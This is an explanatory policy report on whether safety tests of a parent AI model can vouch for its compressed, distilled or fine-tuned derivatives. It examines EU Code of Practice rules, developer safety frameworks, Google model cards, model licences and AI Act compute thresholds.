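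*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a response to Hassett, argues that delays cause deaths. Its example is the heart drug propranolol, which the FDA approved three years after it became available in Europe. It also notes that drugs typically take 10 to 15 years to develop, while AI models often last only 10 to 15 months, and that large companies can handle the paperwork more easily than small ones.

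These arguments against requiring full approval apply even more strongly to requiring it again for every derivative. If governments did require approval for AI models, an abbreviated route like the one for generic drugs would especially help small companies that modify existing models.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in July 2026 that an FDA-style process would at least base decisions on specific risks and offer due process, which Cato considered lacking in the White House's ad hoc vetting of models.

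Other proposals would move further from the drug model. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, the industry and the administration could agree on a body like FINRA, the private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that rules should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. Under their approach, a derivative might have no approved model to match, and the volunteer would fall outside the rules. Comparing the file with its parent model could still help the homework company decide whether to use it.

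### Arguing from similarity

A company can also argue that a system is safe because it resembles one with a good record. Lee and colleagues accept such arguments by analogy, especially when there is little direct evidence, but only with "careful justification of similarity conditions". The argument gets weaker the more the two systems differ in design or use.

In one example, a developer infers that a new AI tool for medical diagnosis is safe because it has the same model architecture, data checks and core safety features as a tool that hospitals have used safely for two years. Only the interface has changed.

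This is less convincing than it sounds, because two models can have the same architecture but different weights, and a new interface may bring a new prompt template or new standing instructions. Any of these differences can change a model's answers. Lee and colleagues warn elsewhere in the paper that a model's behaviour depends heavily on its prompts, tools and users' workflows. The developer would have to show that the new interface didn't affect the diagnoses.

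Singh found that even copies made from the same parent by the same standard method can score differently. A shared parent and method are therefore not enough to show that a 4-bit file is similar to another file, and the evidence has to come from comparing how the two behave.

### Certifying a modified aircraft

Aviation offers another model for derivatives. In the United States and the EU, an aircraft design needs a type certificate before commercial use. Williams and colleagues explain that a company modifying an approved aircraft needs a supplemental type certificate, which covers both the change and its effect on the rest of the aircraft. A company that adds winglets to save fuel, for example, has to show that the aircraft is still safe with them. Minor changes need less scrutiny, while a fundamental redesign of the flight control software may require a new type certificate.

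An aviation-style rule suits AI better than the generic drug approach when a modification is supposed to change what the model does. A company that fine-tunes a model to teach chemistry doesn't want it to behave exactly like the original. Under the rule, the company would test the finished product, including its new training, instructions and tools, and show that the combination was safe. But Williams and colleagues point out that those who modify a model may not know enough about the original to find and reduce the risks they create.

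The Boeing 737 MAX shows how this approach can fail. Boeing had it certified as a changed version of an aircraft that the FAA, the US aviation regulator, first approved in 1967. The new version had larger engines that affected its handling, and the software Boeing added to compensate contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. According to *Certified Safe*, Boeing had persuaded the FAA to waive one requirement and covered up what it knew about unsafe systems. An AI company that tests its own derivative could also leave out bad results, so a regulator or customer would need some way to repeat the tests.

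## When may a developer rely on the tests of another model?

A developer can reasonably rely on another model's tests for dangerous capabilities if the new model is clearly no stronger in the areas those tests cover. The new model's refusals and other safeguards need their own tests. The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) has the most detailed rule on the subject. It lets a developer do less work on a model that is no riskier than one that has already been fully assessed.

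The Code, written by independent experts and published on 10 July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers only models with "systemic risk", which currently means models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral as signatories, and xAI as a signatory of the safety chapter alone. The list doesn't include Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek, whose open-weight models have many derivatives. The homework app's parent model, with 8 billion weights, would normally fall far below the threshold, but the reasoning behind the rule applies to small models too.

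### What counts as a safe reference model?

In Appendix 2 of the safety chapter, the model with the existing assessment is called a safe reference model. It has much the same role as the reference product in drug regulation, and it must meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the Code came out, or its developer has completed the full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent a report to the AI Office, the Commission's oversight body for these models.
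- The developer that wants to rely on it knows enough about its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

The Code assumes that developers know enough about their own models. They can also rely on another company's model, but the Code makes the same assumption about that model only if they have its weights and everything else they would need for a full assessment. Downloading an open-weight model may therefore not be enough.

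Under the first condition, a model released before 10 July 2025 can serve as a reference even if nobody gave it the full assessment, so only the third condition prevents a developer from relying on a poorly tested one. This gap matters less over time, because a developer can use such a reference only for a new model that is no more capable than a model from mid-2025.

### Three conditions for a similarly safe or safer model

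A new model can then qualify as "similarly safe or safer" compared with the reference, but it has to do so separately for each risk. Every signatory must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A model might qualify for weapons but not for cyberattacks.

1. **Scenarios.** After working out how the new model could cause harm, the developer foresees no scenario that is materially different from those for the reference model.
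2. **Benchmarks.** The new model scores no higher than the reference on any of the relevant quick benchmarks, "within a negligible margin of error". The developer may disregard a small increase in capability if it doesn't materially raise the risk.
3. **Known differences.** The developer knows of no difference in design, capabilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards that is likely to raise the risk materially.

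Suppose a company compresses its largest model to run on a laptop. The copy would probably meet the benchmark condition, since compression rarely makes a model more capable. But if the company judged the original safe partly because it could monitor conversations on its own servers, an offline copy would create a new scenario and could fail the first condition.

The Code doesn't set a numerical threshold for "negligible". Some margin is necessary, because two equally capable models will rarely get identical scores. With ten independent benchmarks and no margin, a model exactly as capable as the reference would have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of scoring no higher than the reference on all ten.

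But if the margin is based on random error, a developer can benefit from poor testing. If the reference scores 60% on 200 questions and the new model scores 65%, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so the increase could be dismissed as noise. With 5,000 questions, the margin is about 2 points, and the same increase would exceed it. Drug regulators avoid this problem by making uncertainty count against the manufacturer. Samwald and colleagues aim for something similar by requiring "a sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement errors and missing information, but they let the developer choose its size.

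It is also unclear whether a model that qualifies this way can become the reference for the next one. The appendix does not explicitly rule it out. If developers can chain models this way, small increases they disregard at each step could add up. The FDA prevents this for drugs by measuring every change against the approved recipe.

### What the status spares a developer

The status removes several outside checks but leaves most of the developer's own work in place.

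| Duty under the Code | Similarly safe or safer model |
|---|---|
| Full risk assessment before release | Still applies |
| Tests of safeguards, as far as the safety claim depends on them | Still applies |
| Report to the AI Office, including a justification for the status | Still applies |
| Evaluation by independent outside experts | Waived |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release | Waived |
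| New report every six months for the most capable models | Waived if the model qualifies for every risk identified |
| Public summary of the report | Waived |

A reference model can lose its status, for example if new tests show that it is more dangerous than its developer thought. The developer of a model that relied on it then has six months to find another reference or complete all the skipped work. That is a long time if the newer model is unsafe, but the evidence against the reference may also apply to the newer model. Under a separate part of the Code, a developer that no longer considers a model's risks acceptable must act, if necessary by withdrawing the model.

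The Commission still offers the July 2025 text and lists no revision. The AI Office and the signatories meet in a joint taskforce to discuss how to apply it. Their July 2026 meeting covered monitoring after release and the exceptional cases in which a developer might respond to a competitor's unsafe model, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. The summary doesn't mention Appendix 2.

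Outsiders can't easily tell how often developers use the rule, because developers send their justification to the AI Office and the status removes their duty to publish a summary. Google makes similar arguments in its public model cards but doesn't claim the status by name there.

### The ceiling argument

Behind the rule is a simple argument about capability:

1. Evaluators tried hard to get dangerous performance out of the parent, and it fell short of the danger threshold.
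2. The derivative is no more capable than the parent in that area.
3. The derivative therefore also falls short.

For a compressed copy, the second step is usually sound, because rounding or deleting weights doesn't teach a model anything new. The exception is when the parent has been through unlearning, which rounding can undo. The argument is more secure when the parent is far below the threshold. If the parent is just below it, a small error in either model's tests could change the conclusion.

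Later changes can raise the ceiling on what a derivative can do. Someone could train it further, connect it to a new tool such as a search engine, or give it more computing power to work on a problem for longer. Samwald and colleagues list all three as reasons for a developer to update its risk assessment. A developer that releases weights can't control what others add, so the useful ceiling is what the model could do after a skilled attacker modified it.

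Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it fine-tuned copies to try to make them as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It concluded that even these copies didn't reach its "High" capability level. That result is much more useful for assessing derivatives than a test of the original model alone, but its usefulness depends on how well OpenAI's attempt represents what others could do with better methods or data.

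Compression can also make a model more useful to an attacker by making it cheaper to run. Suppose the parent finds a working software exploit on 2% of attempts and a compressed copy on 1.5%. If the same money buys 10 attempts with the parent or 40 with the copy, the chance of at least one success is 18% with the parent and 45% with the copy. An evaluation that gives both models the same number of attempts would not show this advantage, which matters most for tasks where an attacker can easily recognise a success.

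The developer of a distilled model has to choose which model's test results to treat as an upper limit on its capabilities. DeepSeek's R1 distillations can reason better than the Qwen and Llama models they started from, so reassuring test results for the original Qwen model wouldn't establish a limit for its distilled version. A test of R1 would be a better guide, though the distilled model could still have knowledge from Qwen that R1 lacked.

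The argument gives no reason to think a copy is safe if its parent exceeds the threshold. A copy slightly weaker than a dangerous model may also be dangerous, and its safety then depends on safeguards.

### Can low benchmark scores show that safeguards survived?

Low scores on capability benchmarks aren't evidence that a model's safeguards survived. The refusal rate of Kadadekar's GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 1B fell by 68 points. A copy could score below its parent on every biology and coding test, and so meet the Code's second condition, while complying with harmful requests far more often.

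Adding a refusal test to the benchmarks wouldn't help if the developer applied the condition literally. A derivative that refused less often would have a lower score, and lower scores pass. The developer would have to count harmful answers instead of refusals, so that a higher score meant more risk.

The third condition covers differences in safeguards, but only those the developer knows about. A developer that never compares refusals before and after compression may not know of any. Another part of the Code narrows this loophole by requiring developers to test safeguards, including against jailbreaks and hostile fine-tuning, to the extent that their safety claim relies on those safeguards.

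How much testing the derivative needs therefore depends on why its parent was safe. If the parent couldn't give useful help with a biological weapon even when it complied, a copy that refuses less often adds little to that risk. If the parent could help but refused, the developer has to show that the copy's refusals and filters still work. Neither case covers how the homework app's 4-bit file might respond to a distressed pupil, because the Code's rule is about large-scale risks.

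### How Google treats smaller and updated models

Google's model cards contain the clearest public examples of a developer using one model's tests to assess another. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (December 2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro hadn't reached any of the company's critical capability levels, the points at which a model could pose a severe risk without extra safeguards. Because Flash, a smaller model based on Pro, was less capable, the company concluded, "we can rely on results reported for Gemini 3 Pro". This argument treats the larger model's capabilities as a ceiling on the smaller model's.

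The company made the same argument in July 2026 for two more small models, this time relying on tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026) and *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) both conclude that the new model does not perform materially better than Pro in the areas that the company's safety framework covers. The general benchmark scores in the two cards make this conclusion harder to accept, especially for 3.6 Flash.

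| Benchmark | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (coding) | 54.2% | 54.2% | 58.7% |
| Terminal-bench 2.1 (working in a command line) | 73.8% | 54.0% | 78.0% |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning engineering) | 42.6% | 39.2% | 63.9% |
| OSWorld-Verified (using a computer) | 76.2% | 74.0% | 83.0% |
| GDPVal-AA v2 (office work, rating) | 965 | 1,140 | 1,421 |

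Gemini 3.6 Flash beat 3.1 Pro on every capability benchmark in its card, yet the card describes Pro as the most generally capable model at the time. A model that is better at office work needn't know more about weapons. But Google's framework also covers AI research, and 3.6 Flash scored 21 points higher than Pro on machine-learning engineering. Google may have had more specific tests that justified its conclusion, but the card doesn't include their scores. Google did run extra cybersecurity tests, because earlier Gemini 3 models had come close to the critical level, and found that 3.6 Flash stayed below it.

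The next model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, got its own full assessment. In August 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reported that the model hadn't reached any critical level but had reached the slightly lower alert thresholds that Google sets as an early warning for both cyberattacks and weapons. Some of the experts who tested it got accurate, usable information at every stage of both weapons scenarios. The model was based on 3.6 Flash, whose card has no weapons results of its own, so readers can't tell whether the earlier model had already reached the weapons alert threshold.

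Google still ran some new tests on all four models. It measured how often they gave unsafe answers and how often they refused harmless requests, and specialists outside the development team looked for further problems. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite gave unsafe text answers 8.1 percentage points less often than its predecessor, but needlessly refused 5.3 points more often. Gemini 3.7 Flash gave unsafe text answers 1.2 points more often than 3.6 Flash, although reviewers found that most such cases were false alarms or not serious.

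Google's way of reporting these results makes gradual change hard to follow. Each card gives the difference from an earlier model but not the rate itself, so an increase of 1.2 points could be from 1% or from 20%. The tests also change between cards, and Google warns that the results aren't directly comparable, so a reader can't add up the differences over several generations. None of the four cards gives the numerical precision at which Google tested the model or serves it to customers.

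### What triggers a new assessment?

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which took effect as version 3.1 in April, protects better against gradual change in capabilities. The company compares an updated model with the last version that had a full capability assessment, not just with the previous release. It looks at the model's origin, size, types of input and general benchmark scores, and may run shorter versions of its dangerous-capability tests.

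The same document narrowed the conditions for a new assessment. The previous version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, called for one if a model had meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. Version 3.1 calls for one only if the company also believes the increase could materially undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. This can avoid pointless work, since a model that gets better at reading charts may be no more dangerous. But it lets the company decide that a large general improvement doesn't need a full assessment.

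Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as it stood in 2025, used more specific triggers. The company compared each new model with the last one that had been comprehensively assessed. It required a new assessment if automated tests in risky areas showed an improvement equivalent to four times as much effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as well as computing power. It also required one after six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated, which could catch a series of small updates that would not have looked important individually.

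OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, covers distilled models and small updates if their capabilities rise by an unexpectedly large amount. It also covers changes in how people can use a model, such as allowing fine-tuning or releasing the weights, if an earlier report on the model's capabilities or safeguards no longer applies as a result. This second rule suits derivatives better, because the risk can change even when the weights stay the same.

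A developer can also avoid a detailed report by deciding that a model isn't important enough to need one. Fortune reported that OpenAI published no technical safety report for GPT-4.1 in 2025 because it was "not a frontier model". In the same article, a Google spokesperson said the company would release a fuller safety report "once per model family". Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, worried that this would leave out fine-tuned versions, such as those for coding or cybersecurity, which can behave quite differently from the original.

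The Google and Anthropic triggers all depend on greater capability. A compressed version that had lost many of its refusals but gained no new abilities wouldn't trigger a new capability assessment under either policy. The developer would have to find that loss through its safeguard tests.

### Who decides that two models are similar?

The best reason for letting developers rely on earlier tests is that good evaluations take time and scarce expertise. Samwald and colleagues suggest at least 20 working days for most types of evaluation, and Google published model cards for three new Flash models in July and August 2026 alone. Repeating every expert test on each one could take experts away from testing the most capable model, where a new danger is most likely to appear first. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says the clause on safer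 models is one reason the Code stays focused on the frontier.

The main objection is that developers judge similarity themselves, and they save time and money if they find that the models are similar. They choose the benchmarks, decide which increases are minor and interpret the results. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review that considers the update an improvement overall, criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability. The EU rule worsens this problem by waiving outside evaluation when the developer concludes its model is similar enough.

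Outsiders often can't check the judgement from published results. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that several of the strongest scores depended on internal software, private tests or settings unavailable to the public. It says similar practices are common across the industry, and that Anthropic discloses more about model comparisons than OpenAI and Google do.

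In Europe, the AI Office can act as a check, because it receives the developer's justification and can ask for more samples of the model's answers. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to demand information, get access to models or order a recall, under the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). But these powers are mainly for investigating models already on the market, whereas the FDA decides whether a generic drug is equivalent before anyone can buy it.

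Checking whether two models are similar would take less work than fully evaluating one. An outside evaluator could run the same short tests of dangerous capabilities and safeguards on both models and publish both sets of scores. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, this comparison would have shown whether its gains in coding and machine-learning engineering extended to the areas where Google relied on the results for 3.1 Pro.

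## What do model licences pass on to derivatives?

A model licence can pass on permission to use a model, limits on that use, and notices that must stay with every copy. It can't pass on evidence that a derivative is safe, because its terms cover what people may do with the model and stay the same however much compression or retraining changes the model's answers.

Researchers sometimes fail to distinguish between inheriting a licence and inheriting safeguards. In *COMPOT*, Makhov, Shopkhoev and colleagues (2026) introduced a compression method that replaces each large table of weights with two smaller ones whose product is nearly the same. In the checklist at the end of the paper, they answered that a question about safeguards for releasing risky models didn't apply, and added that compressed models "inherit the usage restrictions, safeguards, and licenses of the corresponding base models".

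A reader can check the claim about licences in the base model's licence, which usually covers modified copies, but the claim about safeguards is a prediction about behaviour and has to be tested. The compressed models did noticeably worse in the paper's main experiments, which measured accuracy and text prediction. At 20% compression, Llama 3 8B's average score on eight benchmarks fell from 70.4% to 64.5%, and its MMLU score fell from 62.2% to 50.1%. These scores don't show whether a compressed model still refuses harmful requests.

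Makhov and colleagues may have meant only that users should keep the same safeguards in place, since elsewhere in the paper they recommend that compressed models follow the same safeguards and evaluations as the originals. That is good advice, but users still have to carry it out. A model licence doesn't show that a compressed version is as safe as the original, just as a patent licence to make a drug wouldn't show that the copy was bioequivalent.

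### Which models count as derivatives?

Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) allows people to make "derivative works" but doesn't define the term. A quantized or fine-tuned copy contains Meta's weights in altered form, so anyone who distributes one must include the licence and a copyright notice, and display "Built with Llama". Anyone who trains another model on Llama's outputs and distributes it must begin its name with "Llama", even if it contains none of Meta's weights. Meta has the same naming rule for Llama 3.2. It is less clear whether the rest of the licence applies to a model trained only on outputs.

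Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which cover versions before Gemma 4, are clearer. They define a derivative as any modified Gemma, any work based on it, or any model made to perform like Gemma by transferring patterns from its weights or outputs. A small model trained from scratch to imitate Gemma's answers therefore counts as a derivative, although Longpre and colleagues would treat it as having no parent. Anyone who distributes a derivative must pass on the terms, bind later users to the same restrictions and mark any files they modified. Most of these duties also apply to companies that only host the model.

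Responsible AI licences, or RAILs, combine broad permission with a list of banned uses. CreativeML Open RAIL-M, the licence for the image generator Stable Diffusion, defines derivatives almost exactly as Google does and also requires people to pass on its restrictions. According to *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025), RAILs covered 12.1% of models on Hugging Face, while standard open-source licences covered 61.5%.

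The most common open-source licences for models, Apache 2.0 and MIT, were written for ordinary software. OpenAI uses Apache for gpt-oss, Alibaba uses it for most Qwen models, and DeepSeek uses MIT for its distilled models. Chae and colleagues found that 223 of the 500 most-downloaded models were under Apache and 63 were under MIT.

The Apache licence defines a derivative as a work based on the original whose changes amount to "an original work of authorship". Rounding weights with a standard program involves little authorship, so the resulting 4-bit file might legally be another form of the original. The distinction makes little practical difference, because the licence's duties apply to both copies and derivatives. The MIT licence doesn't define derivatives.

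| Licence | Quantized copies | Models trained only on outputs | What distributors must pass on | Removing safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | Covered | Name must begin with "Llama"; other duties unclear | Licence, copyright notice, "Built with Llama" | Banned if intentional |
| Gemma, before Gemma 4 | Covered | Covered if made to perform like Gemma | Terms, use restrictions, notice of changes | Bans attempts to get round safety filters |
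| CreativeML Open RAIL-M | Covered | Covered if made to perform like the original | Licence, use restrictions, notice of changes | No specific ban |
| Apache 2.0 | Covered | Not expressly covered | Licence, existing notices, notice of changes | Allowed |
| MIT | Covered | Not expressly covered | Licence text and copyright notice | Allowed |

When a licence requires a notice of changes, the notice only has to state that someone changed the files. The volunteer who made the homework app's 4-bit file could comply without naming the compression method or testing the result.

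### The move to Apache

Google and Meta have both released newer models under Apache 2.0, which has no list of banned uses. Google switched to it with *Gemma 4* (2026). Meta did so in August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-weight model distilled from its larger Muse, as described in Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). The same licence covers Meta's own quantized versions, according to Meta's *Muse Glimmer Model Card* (2026).

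Developers have reason to welcome the change, because they already know how the Apache licence works. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, called it an improvement on "the janky Llama licenses of old". But people who modify these models no longer have any safety conditions to pass on. The older Llama models keep their own terms. Meta edited its Llama licence that same month, but only to update web addresses, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026).

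Some models have conflicting terms. DeepSeek labels its distilled models MIT, but Chae and colleagues point out that the licences of the original base models also apply. Someone who reads only the MIT label on a version made from Llama could miss Meta's restrictions. Alibaba publishes a usage policy for Qwen, but neither the model cards nor the licences mention it. Chae and colleagues argue that the Apache licence is incompatible with such a policy because it already grants users broad rights without limits on use.

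### Accidental loss of safeguards

Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, which is part of the licence, forbids people to "intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures". Someone who retrains Llama to answer every harmful request would breach this rule, but a volunteer whose 4-bit copy refuses less often by accident would not, because the rule covers only intentional changes. Kadadekar's GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 1B shows that an accidental loss of refusals can be large.

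The policy also requires companies to tell users about any known dangers of their AI systems. A company that hasn't tested its compressed copy may have nothing to report, as with the EU Code's condition on known differences. The rule could discourage testing, because the company would have to disclose a bad result.

Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* applies to both Gemma and its derivatives. It too only lists prohibited uses, so it doesn't require anyone to check that a compressed model still refuses harmful requests. A person could remove a model's safeguards without breaching CreativeML Open RAIL-M, as long as nobody then used the model for a banned purpose.

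### Who is responsible if the report doesn't fit the file?

Suppose the homework app gives a pupil dangerous advice, and the company says it relied on the developer's test report. If the parent model was under the Llama 4 licence, the company would have little claim against Meta. Meta provides the model "as is", without a warranty that it is fit for a particular purpose, and makes users "solely responsible" for deciding whether it is appropriate to use. The disclaimer also covers the documentation that Meta distributes with the model, so a test report included there would have no warranty either.

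Under the licence, anyone who uses or distributes the model agrees to cover claims that other people bring against Meta over that use or distribution. If the pupil's family sued Meta, Meta could try to recover its losses from the company.

Google's Gemma terms and the Apache and MIT licences also disclaim warranties. A developer can have good reason to do this even if its tests were sound, because it can't control what thousands of strangers do to its weights and might not release them if it had to guarantee every copy. Some legal duties apply whatever a licence contains, but the licence doesn't guarantee to the company that the 4-bit file behaves like the model in the report.

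The Apache licence lets anyone who redistributes a model offer their own warranty and charge for it. A hosting company could therefore test a particular 4-bit version of a model and sell a guarantee for it, at its own risk.

Permission to change a model doesn't establish that the change is safe. Meta lets developers fine-tune Llama for languages it doesn't officially support if they follow the licence and use policy. But according to a summary in ConductAtlas' *Llama 4 Model Card*, Meta treats use of Llama 4 in languages beyond the 12 it supports as out of scope and leaves safety testing to the developers who deploy it.

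### How often do licence terms disappear?

People often drop or change licence terms when they reuse a model, though estimates vary widely. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) traced popular models into applications on the code-sharing site GitHub. They judged that 35.5% of the 362,424 links between a model and an application violated the model's licence. In 84.9% of these violations, an application with a permissive licence used a model with an AI-specific one. Only 0.4% of the applications that used models with AI-specific licences kept a licence of that kind.

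The 35.5% violation rate depends heavily on how Jewitt and colleagues defined a violation. When they applied two older sets of rules to the same links, the rates were 1.1% and 3.2%. They argue that the older rules leave out duties found only in AI licences, such as passing on use restrictions. But an application's own code can have an MIT licence while the model keeps its original terms. An application that merely downloads the model when it runs may not be distributing the model, so 35.5% could be too high.

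In *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) collected data on 317,133 language models from Hugging Face and found that uploaders had left more than half of the licence and modification-method fields empty. After using software to predict the missing entries, they found 419 distinct sequences of licences from parent to derivative, of which 36.8% were incompatible. The most common problem was a change from a non-commercial licence to one that allows commercial use. Changes from an AI-specific licence to one without its restrictions made up 19.3% of the problems.

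The 36.8% appears to count each distinct sequence once, however many models share it, so it isn't the share of models with a problem. The direction of change is better established. Laufer and colleagues also found that licences tend to become more permissive down a model's family tree, and some models with non-commercial licences have derivatives under the MIT licence.

Even models under permissive licences often come without the licence text. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) checked 4,077 models labelled with MIT, Apache or a similar licence and found that 95.8% lacked the full text. Of the applications that used models with both the text and a copyright notice, only 5.75% kept the notice. On Hugging Face, namton1727's *Missing Apache 2.0 LICENSE File* pointed out that even one of Google's Gemma 4 pages had an Apache label but no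 licence file.

Whether a model comes with a complete licence file doesn't determine whether it is safe. One volunteer's compressed copy of Llama 2 includes Meta's licence, but users can't tell from it how often the copy refuses harmful requests.

Safety documents can also accompany a file they don't describe. The page for arpecious' *Optime 30B* (2026) reproduces Meta's model card for Muse Glimmer and still lists Meta's lab as the author. If someone copies a card like this and changes the weights, readers may mistake the original developer's results for tests of the new file.

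### Can developers enforce the terms?

Developers can withdraw permission from people who breach a licence, but may struggle to find the breach or win in court. Meta's licence requires users to delete the model if Meta ends their permission. Google reserves the right to restrict use of Gemma, "remotely or otherwise". Neither company can normally see what people do with a file on their own computers. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* argues that developers need better ways to track whether users follow the restrictions.

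Chae and colleagues also raise legal doubts. Copyright generally requires a human author, so it may not protect weights that a computer produced through training. American courts have been reluctant to enforce terms that users could reach only through a link they might not have noticed. These objections are strongest against a separate use policy, such as Alibaba's for Qwen, that the licence never mentions.

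American courts have treated the conditions of open-source software licences as binding, which supports the case for enforcing model licences. But the cases that Chae and colleagues cite concern ordinary software and websites. None involves a developer suing someone for distributing a model without its safeguards, so it remains uncertain whether a court would uphold such a claim.

### Could a licence require new tests?

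Chae and colleagues propose a version of the Apache licence written for AI models. Anyone who distributed a modified model would have to state in its model card that they had changed it. The licence would include a use policy, borrowed from Meta's Llama 4, and the developer could end the permission of anyone who seriously breached it. The licence wouldn't require new safety tests, which Chae and colleagues leave to the recommendations in their Safety Card.

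A stricter licence could require people to publish the refusal rates of the parent and the derivative on the same prompts. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Terms of Use* already refer to evidence from outside the licence. They define a "Health Regulatory Authorization" as the approval that a regulator requires for activities such as clinical use or sale, and the regulator still has to give that approval.

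One objection is that use restrictions conflict with open-source norms. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, doesn't accept licences that exclude particular fields of use. Requiring people to document changes fits these norms better, since the Apache licence already requires a notice on modified files. Requiring them to run tests wouldn't exclude any field either, but it would be a new burden on a student who only wanted to share an experiment.

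Compliance is a bigger problem. Most people who upload models under permissive licences don't include the licence text, even though copying it takes about a minute. Few volunteers would probably run safety tests just because a licence required it.

Hosting sites could do more than developers to enforce such a rule. Chae and colleagues suggest that sites remove or hide models that people repeatedly misuse, and ask users to acknowledge safety information before downloading. A site could also require test results once a derivative became popular, which would exempt most hobbyists. Software could check whether the results had been provided, and outsiders could repeat the tests.

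## What does the law require of those who modify a model?

The law rarely requires people to test the safety of a model they have compressed or retrained. The European Union has some of the most detailed rules, but even there, someone who modifies another company's general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties only after a very large amount of extra training. Their main duty is then usually to document the changes. Stricter EU rules for products with sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants, will apply from December 2027 at the earliest.

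The EU's AI Act has separate rules for models and for the systems that companies build with them. In the homework example, the 4-bit file is a model and the app is a system. Most duties fall on the "provider", the person or company that develops a model or system and puts it on the market under its own name.

### The one-third rule

The act acknowledges that people can turn one general-purpose model into another, but it doesn't specify when the modifier becomes the new model's provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), this happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

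For many large language models, the guidelines estimate the number of operations used in training as:

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

*P* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens (words and word fragments) in the training text. A model with 7 billion weights trained on 2 trillion tokens therefore took about 8.4 × 10²² operations, and a third of that is 2.8 × 10²².

A typical quantization method might run 128 passages of sample text, each 2,048 tokens long, through the model, or 262,144 tokens in all. Reading text takes about a third as many operations per token as training on it, so the method uses roughly 2 × 7 billion × 262,144 operations, or 3.7 × 10¹⁵. The volunteer would have to repeat the process more than seven million times to reach the threshold.

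| Change to the 7-billion-weight model | Operations | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Quantizing with 128 passages of sample text | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ | 0.00001% |
| Fine-tuning three times over on 20,000 answers of 500 tokens | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ | 0.005% |
| Further training on 100 billion tokens | 4.2 × 10²¹ | 15% |
| Further training on 667 billion tokens | 2.8 × 10²² | 100% |

If the number of weights stays the same, a modifier who retrains the whole model reaches the threshold only by using a third as much text as the original developer did. Compression will almost never come close to the threshold, however much it changes the model's refusals.

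The model in this example would usually fall outside these rules anyway, because the Commission normally counts a language model as general-purpose only if its training took more than 10²³ operations. The homework app's parent model could qualify. If it had 8 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, about the number Meta used for Llama 3.1, its training would take 7.2 × 10²³ operations. The threshold for a modifier would be a third of that, or 2.4 × 10²³.

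When a modifier can't find out or estimate how much computing power it took to train the original model, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations if that model has systemic risk and a third of 10²³ if it doesn't. This usually makes the test stricter. For the homework app's parent, the threshold would fall from 2.4 × 10²³ operations to 3.3 × 10²², though compression would still use far less than that.

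### Merging and distillation

Merging is harder to fit into the rule. The European Commission expects providers to add up the computation used to train all the merged weights when estimating whether a merged model reaches the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Two models that each took 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train would therefore produce a merged model above the threshold, even though averaging their weights takes very little computing.

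When someone merges two other companies' models, it is unclear whether the second model's training counts as "used" to modify the first. If it counts, a volunteer could become a provider through a few minutes of arithmetic. If it doesn't, almost no merge would make someone a provider.

A developer who distills a model doesn't have to count the operations used to train the larger model. The developer does have to count the operations used to generate the training answers when estimating compute for the systemic-risk threshold, unless those answers are public. A small model can therefore stay well below the threshold even if much of its knowledge comes from the answers of a model far above it.

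### What a new provider has to do

A modifier who crosses the one-third threshold has to document only the modification. Recital 109, in the AI Act's explanatory introduction, gives the example of adding the changes and new data sources to the original documentation. The modifier must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, but both can be limited to the new data. A modifier who releases the model under a free and open-source licence may not have to provide the technical documentation.

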